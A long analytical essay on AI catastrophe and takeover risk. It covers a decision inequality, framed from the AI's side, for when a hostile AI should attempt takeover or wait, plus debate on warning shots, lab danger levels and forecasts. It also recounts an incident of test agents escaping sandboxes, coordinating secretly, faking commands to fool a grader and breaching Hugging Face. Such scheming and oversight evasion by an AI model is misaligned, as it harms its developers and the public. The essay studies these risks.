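If an AI has a 5 per cent chance of success now and a 60 per cent chance later, it should act now only if *r*, the probability of losing the opportunity by waiting, exceeds 1 − 5/60, or about 92 per cent. With 20 per cent now and 30 per cent later, *r* only has to exceed one third. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two chances. An AI whose chance of success doubles every four months should wait unless it is more likely than not to lose the opportunity in the next four months.

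The width of the capability range affects this ratio. An AI that can only just cause a catastrophe has little chance of taking permanent control, while one at the existential threshold has a reasonable chance. The closer the two thresholds are, the more that chance rises with each increase in capability, and the more an AI gains by waiting.

Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over if it acts now, and a 50 per cent risk of losing the opportunity before its capability next doubles. If the range is narrow, that doubling might raise its chance to 60 per cent. Waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance, so it waits. If the range is wide, the doubling might raise its chance only to 8 per cent. Waiting would give it a 4 per cent chance, so it acts now. It then fails 19 times out of 20, and people find out what it was trying to do.

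So a narrow range shortens the warning time and also discourages early attempts that might have failed. But a wide range doesn't guarantee a warning. If the risk of losing the opportunity were 10 per cent instead of 50, the AI in the example would wait in both cases.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality assumes that an AI which misses its opportunity gets nothing. In practice it might get part of what it wants by cooperating, because people reward it or because its successor has similar goals. Fighting is costly even for the side that wins, which is one reason why most human conflicts don't end in war. If missing the opportunity is worth a fraction *v* of what winning is worth, the AI should act now only if

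p(now) > *r* × *v* + (1 − *r*) × p(later).

For the AI with a 20 per cent chance now and 30 per cent later, if *v* is a tenth, *r* has to exceed a half instead of a third for acting now to be the better choice. If *v* is a fifth or more, the AI should not act now, however likely it is to lose the opportunity. Developers could in principle make early attempts rarer by treating AIs well or keeping their promises to them, though this might also remove some of the warnings.

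An AI may also fail without losing everything. A company that caught an AI stealing computing time might retrain it and keep using it, or the AI might have a copy elsewhere. An AI has more reason to act early when it would lose little by failing, and it would usually lose less in a small failed attempt than in a large one. It is therefore more likely to steal or lie early than to kill a million people early.

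If one AI tried and failed, people would probably tighten security, which would lower the odds for other AIs. An AI that expects a rival to try and fail therefore has a reason to act first. This could lead to several attempts in quick succession, with little time to learn from the first.

The inequality's largest omission is how AIs might differ from the one it describes, which has lasting goals, estimates its chances well and acts on the result. An AI might have no lasting goals, or might pursue them inconsistently. It might take something it wants without considering the long-term consequences, as people often do. The inequality is a good guide to what a patient and capable AI would do, but the first dangerous AIs may not be patient or capable, so it is a poor guide to their behavior.

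### Would many copies act together?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in an online post that AI systems would probably resemble one another closely, and that this would make a warning less likely. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a developer would run many copies of one model, and most other organisations would buy access to it instead of training their own. Those that trained their own would imitate what had worked. Developers would also build later models from earlier ones or with their help, so the same hidden goals could pass from one model to the next.

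If the first advanced AI was deceptive and its developers missed this in training, its copies would carry the same flaw almost everywhere. No copy would need to fear a rival with other goals, so the main reason Sotala gives for an AI to act early would largely disappear. The copies could wait for the best moment and defect together, and people might be unable to recover.

One critic replied in the comments that similar algorithms don't guarantee similar goals, because organisations adapt models to very different tasks and this later training might change a model's goals. The critic added that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even two identical systems can conflict if each has selfish goals. Hubinger answered that adapting a general model mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying goals in place.

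The critic also listed five ways in which people could still get a warning:

- An AI too incompetent to have clear goals does something bad, in a way that shows stronger systems would deceive people.
- A hostile AI carries out a deceptive plan badly, and people catch it.
- A hostile AI faces replacement and tries a plan that it knows is unlikely to work.
- A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI is hostile.
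- Another AI demonstrates it.

The critic thinks similarity between systems makes only the last of these less likely. Hubinger thought it also made the second and third less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle and an AI whose replacement shares its goals has little reason to gamble.

Hubinger's argument is strongest for copies of a single model, which share whatever goals training gave them, and weaker for models from competing companies or countries. Even copies would have to agree, without their developers noticing, on when to act, which would require some way to communicate or a signal they could all recognise.

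### Weak and strong warning shots

The critic suspected that Hubinger was relying on a sudden jump from AIs that can barely deceive anyone to AIs that can coordinate a takeover. A third participant disagreed, arguing that AIs could gradually get better at taking over the world, at deceiving people, and at knowing whether they are able to take over. If an AI learned to deceive people and judge its own ability before it could take over, it would know to hide and wait until it could win, so its first attempt would probably succeed.

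The participant compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who want to overthrow their captain keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown slowly.

The critic accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but didn't consider this very important, because people deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can rule the world, and AIs would presumably do the same. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a warning shot. In the discussion, a strong warning shot came to mean an AI that tries to take over the world and fails, and a weak one meant a lesser deception or harm. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm from a deployed model. Finding a deceptive model in the laboratory didn't qualify, just as studying reactor meltdowns is different from experiencing Chernobyl.

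The critic then gave rough probabilities for warnings of different sizes:

| Size of warning | Example | Critic's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some real damage | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | An AI blows up an enemy's building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
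| Strong | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These figures apply only if AI improves without sudden jumps and people haven't solved the problem by the time AIs capable of each kind of harm are doing a significant amount of work. The 20 per cent excludes attempts that only other AIs defeat, because humans would already have lost meaningful control in those cases. The critic chose it mainly because a failed takeover seemed unlikely but impossible to rule out, so it is more an expression of uncertainty than a forecast.

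The first three examples could all happen without killing a thousand people, and the first two without killing anyone. So the table doesn't give a 60 per cent chance that a catastrophe would come before an existential one. If an AI acts alone and aims for control, the most likely lesser catastrophe is a takeover attempt that kills many people and then fails. The critic considered failed attempts of any kind unlikely.

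The third participant expected weak warnings to make institutions only moderately more careful, but a failed takeover to make them much more careful. The critic thought a lesser event could also make them much more careful, particularly if it persuaded experts.

### The first to try may overrate their chances

AIs can misjudge whether they would win, so the first of many to act will tend to be one that has badly overestimated its chances. It will also tend to be less capable than the others, because poor judgement often accompanies weakness in other areas. For both reasons, its attempt is more likely to fail than an average AI's would be.

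Suppose twenty AIs each have a true 5 per cent chance of taking over, and each will act only if it believes its chance is above 50 per cent. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of overestimating its chance that badly, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. Each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of failing, so people would very probably see a failed takeover, even though all twenty AIs would have waited if they had judged their chances correctly.

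If the twenty are copies of one model, they may all make the same estimate, in which case the chance of a mistaken attempt is only about 10 per cent. Variety among AI systems therefore makes a warning more likely, both because their errors differ and because they compete.

Safeguards partly counteract this. If developers block weak AIs' attempts, the first attempt to reach the outside world will come from an AI strong enough to get past the safeguards, and it may be strong enough to win. The better the safeguards, and the longer they keep up with improving AIs, the more capable that first AI will be. Developers could still learn from the attempts they blocked if they noticed them and told others.

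### Why warnings might become rarer

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, starts from the more hopeful observation that weaker systems are easier to correct. They are also more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting when they will be caught. People will therefore probably see some fairly weak AIs seek power in ways nobody intended, and researchers may try to provoke this in contained environments. Carlsmith calls these cases warning shots, so his term includes laboratory results that Hubinger's excludes.

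Carlsmith thinks people should worry a great deal if early AIs with some understanding of strategy lie, break out of containment, get into systems without permission or tamper with their own rewards, because this is important evidence that the methods used to train them don't work well enough. It is better for such evidence to come early, when the systems are easier to control and there is more time to understand the problem. But there is a limit to how early it can come, because the most worrying behaviour, acting well in testing while planning to seek power afterwards, requires an AI that understands itself, people, and the difference between testing and real use. Carlsmith doesn't count false statements by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a warning of this kind.

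If capabilities rise very quickly, there may be little time between the first serious warnings and highly capable AI, although some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher Carlsmith quotes, argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic and would presumably stop building systems that keep failing. Carlsmith thinks relying on this is too optimistic, for three reasons.

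Recognising a problem and giving it more attention may not solve it, and some apparent solutions may correct only the behaviour people can see. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. The training might even teach it which lies those are.

His second reason is that warnings may become rarer as AIs get better at strategy, whether or not their goals have improved. A more capable AI can better predict what people want to see and which attempts they would detect. Developers might conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that a lack of intelligence had caused them. Carlsmith compares early deception to children's lies, which adults easily spot, while lies from adults much cleverer than oneself are far harder to detect.

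He adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, or might not occur, even if AI improves gradually. An AI that comes to understand why power is useful may soon understand why it is bad to get caught, since the two may take much the same ability.

An AI might want power for some time before it can reliably judge whether it would get away with taking it, because the two require different knowledge. An AI can work out from general facts about the world that money would help it, but to steal money unnoticed, it also has to know how a particular bank monitors its accounts. Developers can likewise keep details of their own monitoring secret and change it often. OpenAI's agents were not trying to take over the world when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026, but the attack shows that AIs can misbehave seriously before they are good at avoiding discovery.

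Carlsmith's third reason is that people may go ahead even when they understand the danger. Some will think the risk is lower, and others will accept it for profit, power or the good that AI can do. Careful developers may then feel pressure to keep up with careless ones. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate, more direct and easier to attribute, which could make people respond faster.

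### Accidents and misuse

An AI can cause a disaster by accident, without deciding whether to act or wait. For example, Martin lists automated systems that miscalculate and cause a military escalation nobody intended. Such a system has no hidden aim, so better foresight would make it less likely to cause the disaster rather than more likely to postpone it.

Accidents can still mislead people about AIs with hidden aims. In the story Bostrom uses to introduce the treacherous turn, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." This is true of the trucks and drones, but it stops being true when an AI is clever enough to behave well for strategic reasons. The good safety record then makes people more willing to trust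 such an AI.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to misuse, for a different reason. A terrorist who wants to kill thousands of people doesn't have to wait for an AI that could help kill everyone, and the AI he uses needn't have any plans of its own. There may also be many such people, who don't coordinate and misjudge their abilities in different ways, so the most impatient or overconfident will tend to act first. If AI makes mass killing feasible for them well before it makes a takeover feasible, a lesser disaster could happen even if every AI with hostile aims waits.

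The exception is a group that wants to kill everyone or rule the world. Its members could reason as a patient AI would and wait for better tools. But while they wait, they risk arrest, betrayal by other members and running out of money. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had been trying to build weapons of mass destruction, expected a police raid. It released hastily made, impure sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

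## What safety tests and incidents show so far

AI companies test new models for abilities that a terrorist, or an AI acting alone, could use to cause a disaster, and they sort the models into levels of danger. These levels are the closest thing to a public record of AI's progress toward the threshold for catastrophic harm, but they are rough. Laboratory trials, simulated attacks and the incidents of 2026 are better evidence of what AI can do in practice.

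### Two pairs of levels

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI has two for cyberattacks.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached it |
| CB-2, Anthropic | Replace world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | Not reached by November 2026, in Anthropic's judgement |
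| High, OpenAI | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws automatically | OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 |
| Critical, OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | OpenAI first named a model Critical in September 2026 |

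*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's definitions, describes "basic technical training" as something like an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its rules. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. But replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than helping a team that already has expert support, so a model that falls short of CB-2 today might have met the older definition.

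In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's safety document for the model, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and acknowledges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave the same classification to Claude Opus 5 in July, to Mythos 5.1 in September (according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*), and to Mythos 5.2 in November.

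Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he complains that such decisions depend on "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without saying what result would have put the model over the threshold.

### Why the levels don't measure the range

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it released the model in February 2026, and it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in September. The roughly seven months between these two company decisions may not reflect how long AI took to advance from High to Critical capability. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without firm evidence that it had reached that level, so its models may not have reached High until later.

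The levels are also unevenly spaced. Anthropic first switched on protections against CB-1 kinds of help in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Eighteen months later, it still had not judged any model to be at CB-2. Different companies set these two pairs of levels for different abilities, so there is no reason to expect the gap within each pair to be the same.

More importantly, neither pair of levels separates threats by how many people they could kill. CB-1 and CB-2 differ in who needs the help and whether the weapon is new. A novice who obtained smallpox, a known weapon, might kill millions, while a team of experts with a novel nerve agent might kill a few hundred. The cyber levels differ in how well defended the targets are and how much a human has to do. A Critical model might be able to shut down a country's power grid, but that would be very far from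 killing everyone in the country, let alone everyone on Earth.

AI companies' safety rules rarely state how much harm is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the rules of 12 AI companies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the level of risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The companies have since revised some of these rules.

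### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can know a lot about biology and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the help of AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

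The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core of this process. With AI, 5.2 per cent did (4 of 77), compared with 6.6 per cent without it (5 of 76). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it.

The trial assigned AI access at random, so it is much better evidence of AI's effect than a test in which a model answers biology questions. It shows that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they helped. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would fail to find a statistically significant difference more than two thirds of the time, because so few people in either group finished.

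A small effect could also matter if many people tried. If ten thousand novices attempted such a process, raising their success rate by one percentage point would mean a hundred more successes. But far fewer terrorists than that want to build a pathogen, and they would also have to obtain materials, avoid the police and produce something that spreads.

The trial's main limitation is its age. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, and it considers the latest ones capable of significantly helping people who have basic training. The trial is still a reason to doubt high scores on written tests, but it can't show where the threshold for an AI-assisted pandemic lies at the end of 2026.

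### What experts do with a stronger model

CB-2 concerns teams that already have money and training, so Anthropic tested scientists instead of novices. It gave them 16 hours to work on difficult research problems with Mythos 5.2. One problem involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and another involved rare earths.

Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth exercise said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. That is 120 hours at eight hours a day, so the model made the teams about seven times faster. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, an earlier model, was 8.4 working days.

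No team's plan has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic reports that the model cites research only loosely related to the problem and presents small variations on existing work as more original than they are. A team that followed its advice might quickly produce a detailed plan that would not work.

The exercise measures written plans, so it leaves out the laboratory work that most of the novices could not complete. It also relies on people's opinions of what they could have done without AI, and a comparison group would have been a better test. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic's decision depends heavily on this kind of labour-intensive evaluation. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR identifies dates from May 2026. If experts need weeks to assess each model, a company that releases models every month or two may have trouble keeping up.

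In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The same research can often serve medicine or weapons, so this wording doesn't establish that the scientists meant to hurt anyone. But the incident makes it harder to dismiss misuse by trained people, which is the case CB-2 is about, as hypothetical.

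### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Companies and governments can test cyberattacks more realistically than biological attacks because they can build a network and let an AI attack it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated corporate network for this purpose. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely, including breaking in, stealing passwords and moving from one computer to another. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

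In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps per attempt. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even the bottom of that range could be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

This design shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack without human help, which separate hacking puzzles cannot show. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. The simulation also ended when the attacker controlled the network, so it measured only the ability to break in. Hurting people through the network of a power company or a hospital would require further steps.

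Models have continued to improve at the early steps. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 previously published software flaws in a test, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Defenders benefit too. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser, and each round has left fewer to find.

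### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company with human defenders without being asked to. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

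Many of the agents had tasks that no one could solve as intended. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. One agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could see the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had exchanged more than a thousand messages.

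METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the records of about 1,300 agents to reconstruct what followed. Around 1,200 agents eventually used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next day it discovered that uploading a booby-trapped dataset made the company's servers reveal private files. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

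According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July.

METR and OpenAI give different explanations for why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but believed that a grader would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such grader, so the agents could have passed by submitting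 the flags.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since agents that already had the answers would have had little reason to steal them. But it is not certain, because METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

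On either account, the agents' actions were aimed at a high score, not at power over people. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do.

### A step towards takeover or a badly designed test

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave a much more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating AI companies had disclosed six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the earlier cases, single agents edited a test or opened an answer file, while in July agents formed large teams and worked on projects that outlasted any individual agent.

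Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained a faked action, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents did this to deceive the automated grader, but the records would also have misled a human reader.

Cotra expects that AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems that monitor them. If the company handed more and more work to its models, the agents could gain control of the development of later AI and eventually seize power from governments that depended on it. A commenter on her essay stressed that the six months apply only to the first step.

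Something like the next step has already happened on a small scale. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the company's package store. The agents had no plan to recruit or be recruited, but the episode makes it easier to see how one generation of AI could pass its access on to the next.

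The figure of 50 per cent is much harder to defend. Cotra is comparing how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were, and none of these has a unit. Cheating on a test and ruling a country also differ in more than degree. Agents that can deceive a grader for five days may be unable to deceive a company's staff for two years, or to make a government obey them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the language of takeover altogether. In comments quoted by Common Dreams, she objected that people who call the models "rogue" are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, the rule that determines what a model gets credit for. The models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, with tools that OpenAI had provided. She added that very few people understand how limited sandboxes are. (A sandbox is the closed environment that is supposed to contain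 a model during a test.)

OpenAI's findings support much of this. Only 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for results they got by breaking into off-limits parts of the system, which taught them to do it more. It had also turned off safeguards that its customers' models have. When it later repeated the test with its usual product instructions and software, the tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

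Khlaaf's objection is weaker on access. The agents' instructions were to use one specified flaw, and METR found that the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Khlaaf wrote in July, a month before METR published this finding. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

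The two readings are largely compatible. A faulty reward explains why the agents misbehaved, but it is also one of the main ways researchers expect a dangerous AI to acquire the wrong goals. If OpenAI can reward the wrong behaviour by accident, other companies can too. The faulty reward does not explain how the agents were able to break into a well-defended company, and that skill would be just as dangerous if a criminal had asked them to use it.

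The incident also supports Hubinger's expectation that similar AI systems would coordinate. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased model, and they cooperated without any plan to do so, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But they started a conspicuous attack over a test score and people caught them, whereas his argument would suggest that they would wait until they were sure to win.

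### Other breaches, and fewer escapes in tests

The Hugging Face attack was unusual in its scale, but the behaviour behind it was not so rare. OpenAI called the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and disclosed a fourth case in September. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

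The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe stolen data and compromised computers, which is far less harm than a thousand deaths. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Common Dreams also quotes, called it a "quintessential warning shot" but asked what more evidence people needed "absent a significant real-world incident". So even someone who considered the danger of a catastrophe real and present did not count this attack as a significant incident.

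Later models seem to escape less. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, and the models could solve most of the scenarios only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent. The figure for Mythos 5.2 was 3.1 per cent. If the models behave the same way in real use, Anthropic has eliminated most of these escapes within a few months, while the models' hacking skills were still improving.

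Carlsmith warned that misbehaviour may become rarer in tests because models get better at recognising tests, and the result fits this explanation too. Mythos 5.2 and its public version said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real behaviour harder to predict. Besides these tests, Anthropic relies on monitoring during training, outside testers and research into what happens inside the model. Based on all of this evidence, it rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

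### The upper end of the range

Yudkowsky and Soares's critics expected a stage in which AI is dangerous but people can still beat it. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that this stage exists and that AI had reached it by July 2026. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and broke into a company that was trying to keep intruders out. People then stopped them with ordinary measures. Hugging Face cancelled their passwords, and on 20 July OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and shut down the evaluation. Luck also helped, because many of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR couldn't find out why.

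This makes it less likely that AI will go from harmless to unbeatable in a single step, but it doesn't show how capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe. The WannaCry worm caused no confirmed deaths when it reached hospitals in 2017, so an AI that can break into computers may still be far from able to kill a thousand people by doing so. For biological weapons, the novice trial and the expert exercise suggest that AI from 2025 and 2026 speeds up parts of the work but leaves serious practical obstacles.

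The tests provide almost no evidence about the threshold for extinction. They don't measure whether an AI could keep power plants and chip factories running without people, or find survivors in isolated places. RAND considered both abilities necessary for causing extinction. A model could reach both CB-2 and Critical without having either ability.

There is slightly more evidence about loss of control, because gaining administrator access to an AI company's systems would be an early part of Cotra's scenario, and OpenAI's agents did this in July. They lost the access within days, but they were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people, so the incident doesn't show how long agents that wanted to keep such access could have held it. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances.

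## What forecasts imply about the step from catastrophe to extinction

Nobody has measured the harm thresholds, but forecasters have estimated how likely the harms are. If the same people give one probability for an AI catastrophe and another for extinction caused by AI, dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a catastrophe goes all the way:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe).

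Because extinction also counts as a catastrophe, dividing a forecaster's probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe gives the chance they assign to a catastrophe ending in extinction. Someone who puts catastrophe at 10 per cent and extinction at 1 per cent expects nine in ten catastrophes to leave survivors. A ratio near 100 per cent would mean that the forecaster expects humanity to survive almost no AI catastrophes.

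### The 2022 tournament

The best-known paired forecasts of catastrophe and extinction come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

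*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.13 per cent to an AI catastrophe and 0.38 per cent to human extinction from AI. The AI experts' medians were 12 and 3 per cent. The table compares these with the tournament's medians for nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

| Cause, by 2100 | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe goes all the way |
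|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they roughly agreed that such a catastrophe would have about a four in five chance of stopping short of extinction. Superforecasters also thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. This fits the argument that an AI could keep searching for survivors, whereas a nuclear arsenal would run out of warheads.

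The figures for pathogens make it harder to treat AI as a special case. Experts gave a catastrophic engineered pandemic a one in three chance of causing extinction, while superforecasters gave it about one in eighty. This estimate can therefore depend more on who is forecasting than on the danger. The risk categories also overlap, because an AI could design a pathogen or start a nuclear war.

As a rough comparison, if disasters followed the power law that fits the larger wars, those that killed everyone would be about 32 per cent as frequent as those that killed at least a tenth of humanity (one divided by the square root of ten). The forecast ratios for AI are somewhat lower than this, and those for nuclear war are far lower. Forecasters apparently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one.

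Dividing the median extinction probability by the median catastrophe probability can give a misleading picture of how likely forecasters think a catastrophe is to end in extinction. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 2, 10 and 20 per cent, and the probability of extinction at 2, 1 and 10 per cent, respectively. The medians are 10 and 2 per cent, which gives a ratio of 20 per cent. But the forecasters' own ratios are 100, 10 and 50 per cent, with a median of 50 per cent.

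These forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. None of those answers can show whether 18 or 25 per cent was the right ratio. Faster progress than forecasters expected is a reason to raise the probabilities of both harms, but it could move the ratio in either direction.

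### One ratio, several explanations

The ratio depends on what an AI could do, what it or its user would want, and how well people would defend themselves. Two forecasters could therefore both give 25 per cent for different reasons. One might think that any AI able to kill a tenth of humanity could also kill everyone, but that only a quarter of attackers would want to. The other might think that every such attacker would want to kill everyone, but that only a quarter would have an AI capable of it. The first forecaster believes there is no capability range between 800 million deaths and extinction, while the second believes there is a substantial one.

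The ratio also doesn't show whether a survivable catastrophe would come before extinction. The AI experts' medians imply a catastrophe in 12 of 100 possible futures, with humanity surviving in 9 of those 12. In the other 3, extinction might follow an earlier catastrophe or be the first large disaster. If it is always the first, only the 9 futures in which humanity survives include a warning of this size.

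The tournament's ratio also covers only the last factor of ten in deaths, so it can't show how much harder it is to kill a million people than a thousand. It leaves out permanent loss of control too, unless nearly everyone dies. RAND's study of physical routes to extinction is more useful for understanding what an attacker would need, though it gives no probability.

### Metaculus's forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, asks for the conditional probability directly, so there is no need to divide medians. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95 per cent. A catastrophe again means a fall of at least 10 per cent within five years, but the 95 per cent fall can take up to 25 years.

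In October 2024 the Metaculus forecast was 65 per cent for AI and 8 per cent for a biological catastrophe. A similar question by Tamay, in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, had a median of 1 per cent for a climate disaster. The AI forecast fell to 57 per cent in December (230 forecasters) and 30 per cent by September 2025 (309 forecasters).

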